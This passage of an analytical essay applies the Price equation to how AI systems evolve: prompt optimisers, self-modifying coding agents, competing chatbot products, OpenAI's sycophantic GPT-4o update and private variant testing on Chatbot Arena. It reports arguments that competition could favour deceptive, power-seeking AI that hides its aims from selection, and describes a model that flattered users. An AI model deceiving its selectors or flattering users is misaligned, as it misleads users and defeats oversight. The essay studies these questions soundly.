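A later paper, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* by Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025), suggests that the hidden transfer is easy to disrupt. It traces most of the transfer to a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Two students with the same base model and the same teacher can therefore inherit different amounts, depending on how the developer prepared the data.

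## Prompts and agent programs as units

A developer can also improve an AI system without changing its weights, by rewriting a prompt or the code of an agent. An agent is software that lets a language model use tools and work through a task in steps. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.23 to 54.85 on six benchmarks by rewriting prompts. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which changed the weights, reached 48.91 and needed about six times as many attempts at the tasks.

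In automated searches of this kind, a language model rewrites earlier texts, a program scores the results, and the scores influence which texts the model rewrites next. The software usually logs the parent of each new text, so the parent-offspring mapping comes from records, as it does for copied weights. Analysts can also compare parent and child line by line, which is far more informative than comparing two sets of weights.

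### Prompt optimisers

GEPA works on systems that call a language model several times, each time with a different prompt. It keeps a pool of candidates, each a complete set of these prompts, and starts with one. In each cycle, GEPA picks a candidate, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and collects the outputs, the scores and any comments, such as error messages. A language model reads this record and rewrites one of the candidate's prompts to make a new candidate. If the new candidate does better than its parent on the same batch, GEPA records which candidate was the parent, adds the new one to the pool and tests it on a separate validation set. If not, GEPA drops the new candidate.

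To pick the next candidate to rewrite, GEPA first finds the top scorers on each validation task. It then removes any candidate that another one dominates and chooses among the rest with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each scores highest. A candidate with a low average score can therefore have descendants if it scores highest on at least one task.

The prompt optimiser *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) defines a "unit of evolution" as a set of task-prompts together with a mutation-prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite them. The program draws two units, compares their scores and overwrites the loser with a rewritten copy of the winner. If the two units score 0.40 and 0.60 and the rewritten copy scores 0.70, the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The winner has two descendants, itself and the copy, and the loser has none. The selection term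 of the Price equation is therefore 0.10, and the within-unit term is 0.05, the average difference in score between the winner and its descendants.

Promptbreeder also rewrites the mutation-prompts, so a unit can pass on a new way of producing variation. One of its nine rewriting methods creates a task-prompt from the problem description alone, so that prompt has no parent prompt and counts as an entrant.

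### Searching for programs and agents

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve draws a parent and several other programs, called inspirations, from its database. It puts them all in a prompt and asks a language model for edits, then applies the edits to the parent, scores the child and stores it. One search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969.

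*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of AlphaEvolve, calls the evaluator the "fitness function". In the Price equation, however, the evaluator's score is a trait, and a program's fitness depends on how often AlphaEvolve draws it as a parent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar search to agents that edit their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests. The system picks a parent agent from an archive, and a separate model proposes one improvement based on the parent's failed tasks. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code. The modified copy, or child, joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. About half of the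 new agents passed this check.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10(z − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where z is the share of test tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent with z = 0.50 and nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One with z = 0.20 and no children gets 0.047, so its chance is almost the same.

| System | Unit | Trait | What gives a unit more descendants | Logged parent |
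|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Set of prompts | Average validation score | Top scores on individual tasks | Set that the model rewrote |
| Promptbreeder | Task-prompts and a mutation-prompt | Accuracy on a batch of questions | Winning comparisons | Winner of the comparison |
| AlphaEvolve | Program | Evaluator's score | Frequent draws from the database | Program that the model edited |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code | Share of tasks solved | High score and few working children | Agent that modified itself |

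In GEPA, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, parents normally stay available after rewriting, so they also count as their own descendants.

Several successors have changed the unit. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that evolve strategies, skills or groups of prompts instead of single programs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) improves coding agents through what it calls comparative evolution. Live-SWE-Agent, covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, so one agent may change many times between two counts.

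The choice of trait can determine whether the total change in an evolved agent is positive or negative. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared 16 evolved agents with their starting versions on reliability (how consistently they succeed) and coverage (how many tasks they can reach). Eleven agents improved in reliability and ten in coverage, but in four the two measures moved in opposite directions.

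### Informed rewriting

Random mutation hardly changed the average score in one of Bassett's experiments. A language model can make more useful changes because it has general knowledge and often a record of what went wrong. For example, GEPA expanded a one-line instruction for writing a search query into a page of advice, including advice to look for documents the first search had missed. If children tend to score higher than their parents, the within-unit term accounts for much of the improvement.

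The logged changes can exaggerate this effect. Suppose a prompt scores 0.50 and the model writes four new versions, which score 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65. Rewriting adds 0.025 on average. If GEPA keeps only the two versions that beat the parent, their average is 0.60 and the logged Δz is 0.10. The other 0.075 comes from choosing among the rewrites, and an analyst can separate it only if the software also logs the rejected versions.

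Pelleriti and colleagues collected full records of 121 searches by four systems, including GEPA. They took 36 programs that had set a new best score and resubmitted the prompt behind each one ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs reached a median of 0.76 of the original score. This suggests that the same prompt can reproduce much of a program's score. It is weaker evidence that the prompt can reproduce the improvement over the parent, because a new program that only matched the parent might also reach 0.76. Pelleriti and colleagues classed one result with a ratio of 0.96 as a return to the parent.

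They also had a model label every edit by kind. The most common edits adjusted numerical constants, but edits that added an external library were more likely to raise the score (odds ratio 3.58). An analyst could divide the within-unit term by kind of edit, much as Bassett and colleagues divided it by operator. However, two thirds of the edits had more than one label, so the parts would overlap.

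A further test took programs from the middle of searches on mathematical problems and adjusted only their constants, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result matched or beat the best program the original search had found. Such tuning counts as selection if the unit is the program's full text, because each setting of the constants is then a separate unit. If the unit is instead the program's structure, with the constants left open, tuning is within-unit change.

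A program's parentage is also less clear than it appears in the logs. Suppose AlphaEvolve edits a program that scores 0.40, the prompt also contains an inspiration program that scores 0.70, and the child scores 0.68. Measured from the logged parent, Δz is +0.28. If the language model took the child's method from the inspiration, the child is better described as an imperfect copy of the inspiration, with a Δz of −0.02. The equations for merged models can divide a child between several parents, but the log does not show how much the language model took from each.

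GEPA's optional merge step avoids this problem by taking each prompt whole from one of two candidates. If the analyst treats individual prompts as the units, each has one parent, as with Gardner's gametes. But GEPA scores only complete sets of prompts, so an individual prompt has no score.

Comparing the texts is not a reliable substitute for records of parentage. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the lines added during a search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. A program can therefore contain a line that is missing from its parent but present in a more distant ancestor.

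The texts shown to the model also affect the variety of its output. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that showing the model earlier designs chosen by an evolutionary rule improved performance but made the resulting agents less diverse.

### Experiments that remove or weaken a part

Zhang and colleagues tested altered versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, which consists of bugs reported in real software, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

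| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always rewrites the highest scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent does all the rewriting | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always rewrites the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The last version comes closest to removing selection, because scores no longer affect which agent the system rewrites. Almost all of the improvement disappears, even though a language model still makes informed changes. Without an archive, the system cannot return to an earlier agent after a bad change, so every later agent inherits the change.

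When the starting agent does all the rewriting, the search continues, but the agents' improvements no longer help them rewrite code, and the gain on SWE-bench falls from 30 points to 19. No version removes rewriting completely, but doing so would leave the score at 20.0, because the archive starts with one agent and would contain only copies of it.

On SWE-bench, removing the choice of parent lowers the score by 27 points and keeping the rewriting agent fixed lowers it by 11. These losses sum to 38 points, more than the 30 gained, so they are not shares of the gain. They also do not correspond to the two terms of the Price equation. If an analyst compares only the starting agent with the final archive, the entire change is within-unit, as it was for a single training run. Selection appears only if the analyst also takes counts at intermediate points.

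Random variation between runs is probably too small to explain the differences. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and obtained an average of 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The altered versions scored at least 8 points below the full system.

Agrawal and colleagues changed only the rule by which GEPA picks a candidate to rewrite. On four benchmarks with an average starting score of 48.84, always rewriting the best candidate added 6.05 points, keeping a pool of the four best added 5.11, and GEPA's usual rule added 12.44. Always choosing the best candidate makes the selection term for a cycle as large as possible, yet it led to worse final results in both systems. In GEPA, the search kept rewriting one good prompt without improving it.

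Both the evolutionary search and the rewriting model also mattered in AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues report that ablations gave worse results without the search and better results with a stronger model.

### Scoring a whole branch of descendants

Choosing the best agent may fail because a good agent does not always have good descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents with higher coding scores are also better at improving their own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) by calculating how well each agent's score predicted the best score among its descendants. They also tested SICA, a similar system in which the best agent so far does the next round of rewriting (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026).

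| Predictor | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score in SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Agent's own score in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Branch score in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent together with all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. The score is the number of tests they have passed divided by the number they have taken. Suppose agent X passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 5 and 4 of 10. Its clade scores 15/30, or 0.50. Agent Y passes 4 of 10, but its two children pass 7 and 8 of 10, so its clade scores 19/30, or 0.63.

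A search based on agents' own scores would favour X, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually favour Y. The machine draws a random value for each agent from a distribution based on the passes and failures in that agent's branch, then rewrites the agent with the highest value. An agent whose branch has few test results can therefore still be chosen.

To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues calculated the branch score's correlation without the part of the branch that contained the best descendant. The figures in the table give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without that weighting, the branch score's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.512 against 0.444 and 0.406. Each of the three systems also grew its own tree of agents, so differences between the trees may explain part of the gap.

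The Huxley-Gödel Machine produced a modestly better final agent, which solved 34 of the 60 tasks, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's and 30 for SICA's. It used less than half as much computing time as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

This result concerns units because the selection term for the same decision can be negative when the units are agents and positive when they are branches. Suppose a search must choose between agents X and Y and keeps only the new children. Earlier children averaged 0.45 for X and 0.75 for Y, and the new children score similarly. With branches as units, let the trait be the average score of an agent's children.

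| Choice and unit | Mean before | Mean after | Selection term | Within-unit term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, agents as units | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Y, agents as units | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| Y, branches as units | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0 |

Choosing X looks like successful selection until the within-unit term more than cancels it. Altenberg's split shows what a search should look for. Since z + Δz = z′, the terms Cov(w, z) and Cov(w, Δz) add up to Cov(w, z′), and so

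Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz)

For a given set of possible children, the choice of parents affects the next mean only through the first term, which depends on the children's scores. Those scores are not known in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's prospects from its existing descendants. A new agent has no descendants, so its branch score is its own score.

Branches also overlap, because every agent inside a branch starts a smaller branch of its own. To use branches in the Price equation, an analyst first has to divide the tree into branches that don't overlap, or the shares will add up to more than 1.

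### The same text on a different model

A prompt or agent program can be scored only when it runs with a model. Zhang and colleagues ran the starting agent and the best evolved agent with models other than the one used in the search, without changing the agents' code. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench tasks each agent solved.

| Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini |
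|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Evolved agent | 50.0 | 59.5 | 33.0 |

If the population consists of these two programs in equal shares and the developer switches to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each program has itself as its only descendant. The selection term is therefore zero, and the within-unit term is the average of −1.0 and +9.5, or +4.25 points. Switching to o3-mini instead gives a within-unit term of −7 points. Neither program is rewritten in either case, although within-unit change in a search log would normally suggest rewriting.

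An analyst can divide Δz into a part due to the text and a part due to the model, but the size of each part depends on which is changed first. Going from the starting agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the evolved agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet adds 39.5 points. If the text changes first, the text contributes 30 points and the model 9.5. If the model changes first, the model contributes −1 point and the text 40.5.

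The order matters less when a new model raises every text's score by about the same amount. Agrawal and colleagues moved prompts from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini without changing them. The average score rose by 7.80 points for the original prompts (from 45.23 to 53.03) and by 7.18 points for the optimised prompts (from 54.85 to 62.03).

The unit could instead be a text paired with a particular model. If a developer runs the optimised prompts on both models and then retires the Qwen3 version, the mean rises from 58.44 to 62.03, and selection accounts for the whole increase. This choice of unit suits a developer who had both pairs available, but it is less suitable when a provider replaces the model behind a service and users cannot keep the old one.

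### Copying without a log

People also share prompts in messages, documents and online posts, usually without recording where the prompts came from. In an invented example, 20 per cent of users use prompt P, which scores 0.60, and 80 per cent use prompt Q, which scores 0.40. A year later, half use P and the other half use a new prompt, R, which scores 0.50. The mean score has risen from 0.44 to 0.55.

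| Origin of R | Selection term | Within-unit term |
|---|---|---|
| Users edited Q | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Users edited P | +0.16 | −0.05 |

Surveys of the prompts in use at the two dates would establish the total change but not which row is right. R might also be an entrant that someone wrote without seeing either prompt. Even identical wording does not prove copying, because two people may write the same short instruction independently.

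Without a log, the analyst also loses the prompts that people tried and abandoned between the surveys. If the provider changed the model during the year and nobody recorded the date, the analyst may not know which model produced the earlier scores. Retesting the old prompts on the new model would give them different values of z.

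## Deployed products as units

People who use a chatbot usually choose a named product, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, rather than a checkpoint or a prompt, and most know little about the system behind it. Businesses that buy AI for their staff also choose among products, and developers decide which products to launch, update and withdraw. The product is therefore a reasonable unit for explaining why the answers the public receives have become more agreeable.

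Products also have an obvious fitness, which is their new share of all use divided by their old share. A product that grows from 10 to 15 per cent of all use has a fitness of 1.5, whether or not its developer has copied any weights. Usage shares also reflect how much each product is used, whereas in a plain count of the models on Hugging Face, a model with no users counts as much as one with millions. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), so a single update to it could change the average for the whole market.

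### Competition among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ, some must survive and multiply more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three because many different systems exist, people adopt some more widely than others, and developers build new systems from old ones. Natural selection usually favours organisms that look after their own survival and spread, so he expected AI systems to develop similar tendencies. He thought that companies and governments would adopt whichever agents helped them beat their rivals, and that those agents would tend to deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

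In their 2024 reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Hendrycks counts such breeding as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's definition allows this, but they object that Hendrycks bases his prediction of selfishness on what happens when selection is blind. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and discontinue, so these systems are more like domesticated animals than wild ones. That does not make them safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

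Price's definition of selection leaves out preferences and decisions, so the selection term covers both blind and directed selection. The dispute is about the sign of Cov(w, z) when z is a trait such as deceptiveness. Hendrycks expects it to be positive under strong competition, while Boudry and Friederich expect it to depend on what customers, developers and regulators reward. They point to commercial aviation, where airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety and flying became much safer. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because it can cause harm in many more ways than an aircraft and engineers do not fully understand how their models work.

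An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. For the explanation to be Darwinian, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. They set aside deception that arises in some other way, because natural selection would not be its cause. A developer would still have to deal with it, and if it arose during the training of a product's new model, the Price equation would include it in the within-unit term. Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect dangerous traits to evolve if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources.

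Boudry and Friederich note that companies often borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent among products are tangled. An analyst who counts products can miss this kind of spread. Suppose one product wins praise for its flattering tone and every rival copies the tone, but no users switch products. Each product has a fitness of 1, so the selection term is zero, even though the tone spread because it was popular. An analyst who counted tones instead of products would find selection.

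### How economists divide productivity growth

Economists face a similar problem when they study productivity, which is how much a firm or plant produces from its labour and other inputs. An industry's productivity is the average for its plants, weighted by their shares of output or employment. It can rise because individual plants improve, because more productive plants gain share, or because plants open and close.

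In *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) divided the change in aggregate productivity into five parts. Their formula works equally well for AI products if z is a product's agreement with false claims and q is its share of usage. In a hypothetical market, product L never agrees with false claims. Its developer withdraws it, and a new product, M, enters.

| Product | Share before | Share after | z before | z after |
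|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| K | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| L | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | none |
| M | 0 | 0.20 | none | 0.30 |

The mean rises from 0.20 to 0.34. With Δqᵢ = q′ᵢ − qᵢ, the five parts are as follows.

| Part | Products covered | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within | Continuing | Σ qᵢΔzᵢ | 0.04 |
| Between | Continuing | Σ Δqᵢ(zᵢ − z̄) | 0.02 |
| Cross | Continuing | Σ ΔqᵢΔzᵢ | 0.02 |
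| Entry | New | Σ q′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − z̄) | 0.02 |
| Exit | Withdrawn | −Σ qᵢ(zᵢ − z̄) | 0.04 |

The link to the Price equation follows from the definition of fitness. Since q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ, the change in share Δqᵢ is qᵢ(wᵢ − 1). If there are no entrants, the selection term is

Cov(w, z) = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)(zᵢ − z̄) = Σ Δqᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)

A withdrawn product has Δqᵢ = −qᵢ, so its contribution to this sum is the exit part. The selection term is therefore the between part plus the exit part. The within-unit term is

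E(w Δz) = Σ q′ᵢΔzᵢ = Σ qᵢΔzᵢ + Σ ΔqᵢΔzᵢ

which is the within part plus the cross part. In the example, selection contributes 0.06, within-unit change contributes 0.06 and the entrant contributes 0.02. Frank's equation for entrants gives the same three amounts.

In *Population thinking and evolutionary economic analysis*, the economist Andersen applied the Price equation directly to industries and populations of firms, and called the within-unit term an innovation effect. *Population Thinking, Price’s Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* (2004) presents the equation as a way to account for economic change and as a starting point for explaining it. Later, in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, Andersen and Holm used it to study selection that narrows or widens the spread of a trait. This is useful when a change doesn't show in the average, as when users leave moderately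 agreeable products for very blunt and very flattering ones.

The entry and exit parts depend on what new and withdrawn units are compared with. Foster and colleagues' formula uses the old mean. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) uses the survivors' average at the same date, which rises from 0.25 to 0.35 in the example.

| Contribution | Foster and colleagues | Melitz and Polanec |
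|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Entry | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Exit | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Product M agrees more often than the old market did but less often than its current rivals, so its contribution is positive in the first comparison and negative in the second. Melitz and Polanec defend their comparison with a case in which all firms are equally productive and their productivity grows at the same rate γ. If some firms leave and identical ones replace them, growth is still γ, so entry and exit should contribute nothing. But under Foster and colleagues' formula, entrants contribute γ times their market share.

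Melitz and Polanec interpret the survivors' part as the growth that would have occurred without entry or exit. The arithmetic doesn't support this interpretation, at least for AI products, because K's developer may have made K more agreeable in response to M. The choice of method also made a large difference to results on real data. Productivity in Slovenian manufacturing rose by 40 to 50 per cent between 1995 and 2000, and Melitz and Polanec found that the other methods could misstate the contributions of entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points. Their method attributed two to three times as much growth to shifts in market share among surviving firms as the others did.

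Foster and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of productivity per unit of combined inputs, in which the within-plant part accounted for 23 to 100 per cent of growth. The studies covered different countries and periods and used different methods, so the range does not measure the effect of method alone, but it does suggest that we should not expect a typical figure for AI products.

An analyst must also decide what counts as use. Suppose one of two products agrees in 0.20 of its answers and the other in 0.40, and the first has 60 per cent of the users but produces only 30 per cent of the answers. The mean is 0.28 when weighted by users and 0.34 when weighted by answers. Weighting by answers is better for a trait measured per answer. Foster and colleagues similarly regard employment as the appropriate weight for output per worker, and hours for output per hour.

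However, this choice makes the calculation sensitive to counting errors. If a log records too many answers from a product, the product's usage share will look too high and its rate of agreement too low. Foster and colleagues show that random errors of this kind make the cross part too low and the within part too high. Averaging the earlier and later values reduces the problem, but the within part then includes some of the effect of changing shares.

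### New models under an old name

A firm usually remains the same firm when it buys new machines, but it is less clear that a chatbot remains the same unit when its developer replaces the model. Suppose products X and Y each have half of all use, with agreement rates of 0.20 and 0.40. X's developer then replaces its model, without announcing it, with one that has an agreement rate of 0.40, and X's share of use rises to 0.70. The usage-weighted mean agreement rate rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

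With products as units, X has a fitness of 1.4 and Y has a fitness of 0.6. The selection term is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.40 − 0.30 = −0.04. The within-unit term is 0.70 × 0.20 = +0.14. Users moved towards X, which was initially less agreeable, and X became more agreeable.

If the units are model versions, X's old version has a fitness of zero and its new version can count as an entrant, which leaves Y's version as the only survivor. The result depends on whether the analyst compares the entrant with the rest of the later population, as in Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equation, or with the earlier mean, as in Frank's.

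| Units | Selection term | Within-unit term | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | −0.04 | +0.14 | none |
| Versions, entrant compared with later population | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Versions, entrant compared with earlier mean | +0.03 | 0 | +0.07 |

In the second row, all of the change comes from losing the less agreeable version. The new version agrees exactly as often as Y's, so including it doesn't change the later mean.

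Treating the new version as an entrant is a choice of mapping. If the developer fine-tuned it from the old version, the old version is its parent through the weights, and the terms are again −0.04 and +0.14. If X's developer instead switched to the model that Y uses, that model's share rose from 0.50 to 1, the selection term is +0.10, and there is no entrant. An outsider who sees only the name X cannot tell which happened.

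The product calculation also does not show the order of events. If users began moving to X only after the replacement, each product already agreed in 0.40 of its answers, so nobody moved to a less agreeable product. If the analyst counts once after the replacement and again after the users moved, the within-unit term is +0.10 in the first step, and both terms are zero in the second. Foster and colleagues' formula shows the difference in a single calculation, with a within part of +0.10, a between part of −0.04 and a cross part of +0.04.

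A product's behaviour can change even if its models stay the same. Suppose a chatbot sends half its prompts to a small model that agrees with false claims in 50 per cent of its answers, and half to a large model that does so in 20 per cent. If the developer then sends 80 per cent of prompts to the small model, the chatbot's overall rate of agreement rises from 35 to 44 per cent. This rise of 9 percentage points is within-unit change if the product is the unit, but selection if the models are the units.

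### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce the problem. On 28 April, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

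OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes separate failures in training and in the decision to release. The training changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and updates meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

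The new version's results on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' positive response.

If versions are the units, the release was selection between the old version and the new one. The training changes were within-unit change if the old version counts as the new one's parent. In an invented example, the old version agrees with false claims in 0.20 of answers and the new one in 0.35. The developer starts with two copies of the old version and retrains one, which raises the mean rate from 0.20 to 0.275. Releasing the retrained copy then raises the mean to 0.35. Training and release each contribute 0.075 because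 the two copies have equal weight. If the copies were weighted by their share of users, and the retrained copy served only 1 per cent of users during the test, training would contribute 0.0015 and the release 0.1485.

If products are the units, the entire rise of 0.15 is within-unit change, because ChatGPT remained the same product. Users' preferences in the test were not selection among products, because no users had to switch products. Their ratings during training, however, produced selection at a lower level, among sampled outputs.

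The rollback also complicates usage shares. The old version's share was zero once the release was complete, so calculating its fitness when OpenAI restored it would require dividing by zero. It would therefore count as an entrant, even though it was a copy of a model that people had used a few days earlier. An analyst can avoid this by counting all the versions that OpenAI could have deployed, but then the shares no longer measure use.

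User approval thus influenced both the training and the decision to release. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to refine its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy, to test for sycophancy before release, and to allow behaviour problems to block a launch.

The episode partly supports each side of the dispute about competition. People controlled the selection, yet they chose a version with a trait that OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged, because the trait pleased users in a short test. However, people noticed the problem and reversed the choice within days. Sycophancy is also very different from the self-preservation and power-seeking that Hendrycks predicted.

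A full calculation would need the rates of sycophancy in both versions on the same prompts, the number of rejected candidates, and the share of users in the test. OpenAI's account gives none of these figures. It says that post-training starts from a pre-trained base model, so if descent is traced through weights, the new version descends from a base model rather than from the version it replaced. The invented calculation instead treats the new version as a retrained copy of the old one. The effects of the individual training changes may also not add up to the total, since OpenAI suspected that the problem came from their combination.

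### Private variants on a leaderboard

Developers also select among versions before the public knows they exist. Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and the site ranks models by score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many variants privately and that the site did not require them to publish every score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google.

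Publishing the best of 27 variants is entirely selection, as is releasing one saved checkpoint. The selection term for the score is the winner's score minus the average of all 27. Singh and colleagues could not calculate this term for Meta without the private scores. Instead, they simulated the process and gave two different estimates of the gain, about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing twenty.

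Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. Its objection to the size of the estimates is sound. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of ten exceeds the average by about 1.54σ and the best of twenty by about 1.87σ. A gain of 100 points from ten variants therefore requires a σ of about 65, while a gain of 50 points from twenty requires about 27.

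Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on the real site. They submitted the same checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical checkpoints' scores overlapped, so the difference was consistent with chance. But a developer who publishes only the higher score can still benefit from chance, at least temporarily.

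The Price equation can separate this luck from a real difference. The identical checkpoints' scores averaged 1060.5, so publishing the higher score gives a selection term of +8.5. Both copies have the same true quality, and new votes should on average bring the published score back down. If 1060.5 is their true score, the later measurement adds a within-unit term of −8.5, although the model has not changed. If the trait is true quality instead of the measured score, both terms are zero.

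Arena estimated that luck would add only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes arrived. It argued that any substantial lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Singh and colleagues' model of the process included real differences between variants as well as luck, so their simulated gains do not directly estimate the effect of luck alone. Arena also said that any developer could test multiple variants if the site had capacity. It promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release.

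Arena had stressed in an earlier reply that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the main point, because a developer can use the private scores to choose which model to release. The rule prevents a developer from publishing one model's score under another's name but still allows selection among variants.

Discarded variants can also influence later models through the data they collect. Developers who run models through their own interface receive the prompts users submit, and testing more variants brings in more prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased their own variants from one to three, their share of prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. In a separate experiment, increasing the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark,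 from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objected that this benchmark uses 500 fixed examples and an AI judge, so the result does not show a similar gain on the live site. Still, a variant whose weights no later model inherits may have descendants through its data, and the effect of that data would fall within a later model's training.

A calculation for Llama 4 would require the scores and vote counts of all 27 variants, and Meta's reasons for choosing among them. It would also require knowing which variant reached users, since Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. If users received a different version, the leaderboard's winner had a fitness of zero in deployment. Voters may prefer agreeable answers, in which case choosing the highest scorer would also tend to select for agreement with false claims. Testing this would require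 access to the discarded variants, because scores alone do not measure such agreement.

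## How the choice of unit and time span changes the result

Analysts studying the same rise in agreement can get different values for the two terms of the Price equation, depending on whether they count products, runs or output types. For example, suppose runs A to D all belong to one product line, and every run and every later copy gives the same number of answers. The mean rate of agreement then rises from 0.25 to 0.50 for every choice of unit, but the sizes of the two terms depend on the unit.

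| Unit | Fitness w | Selection term | Within-unit term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product line | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Run | 0 for A and B, 2 for C and D | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Output type | 2 for agreeing answers, 2/3 for the rest | 0.25 | 0 |

The product line is the only member of the population at both counts, so the selection term is zero, as it is for a single training run, and the product line's own Δz is the full 0.25. In the original calculation, which used runs as the unit, keeping C and D contributed 0.10 and further training contributed 0.15.

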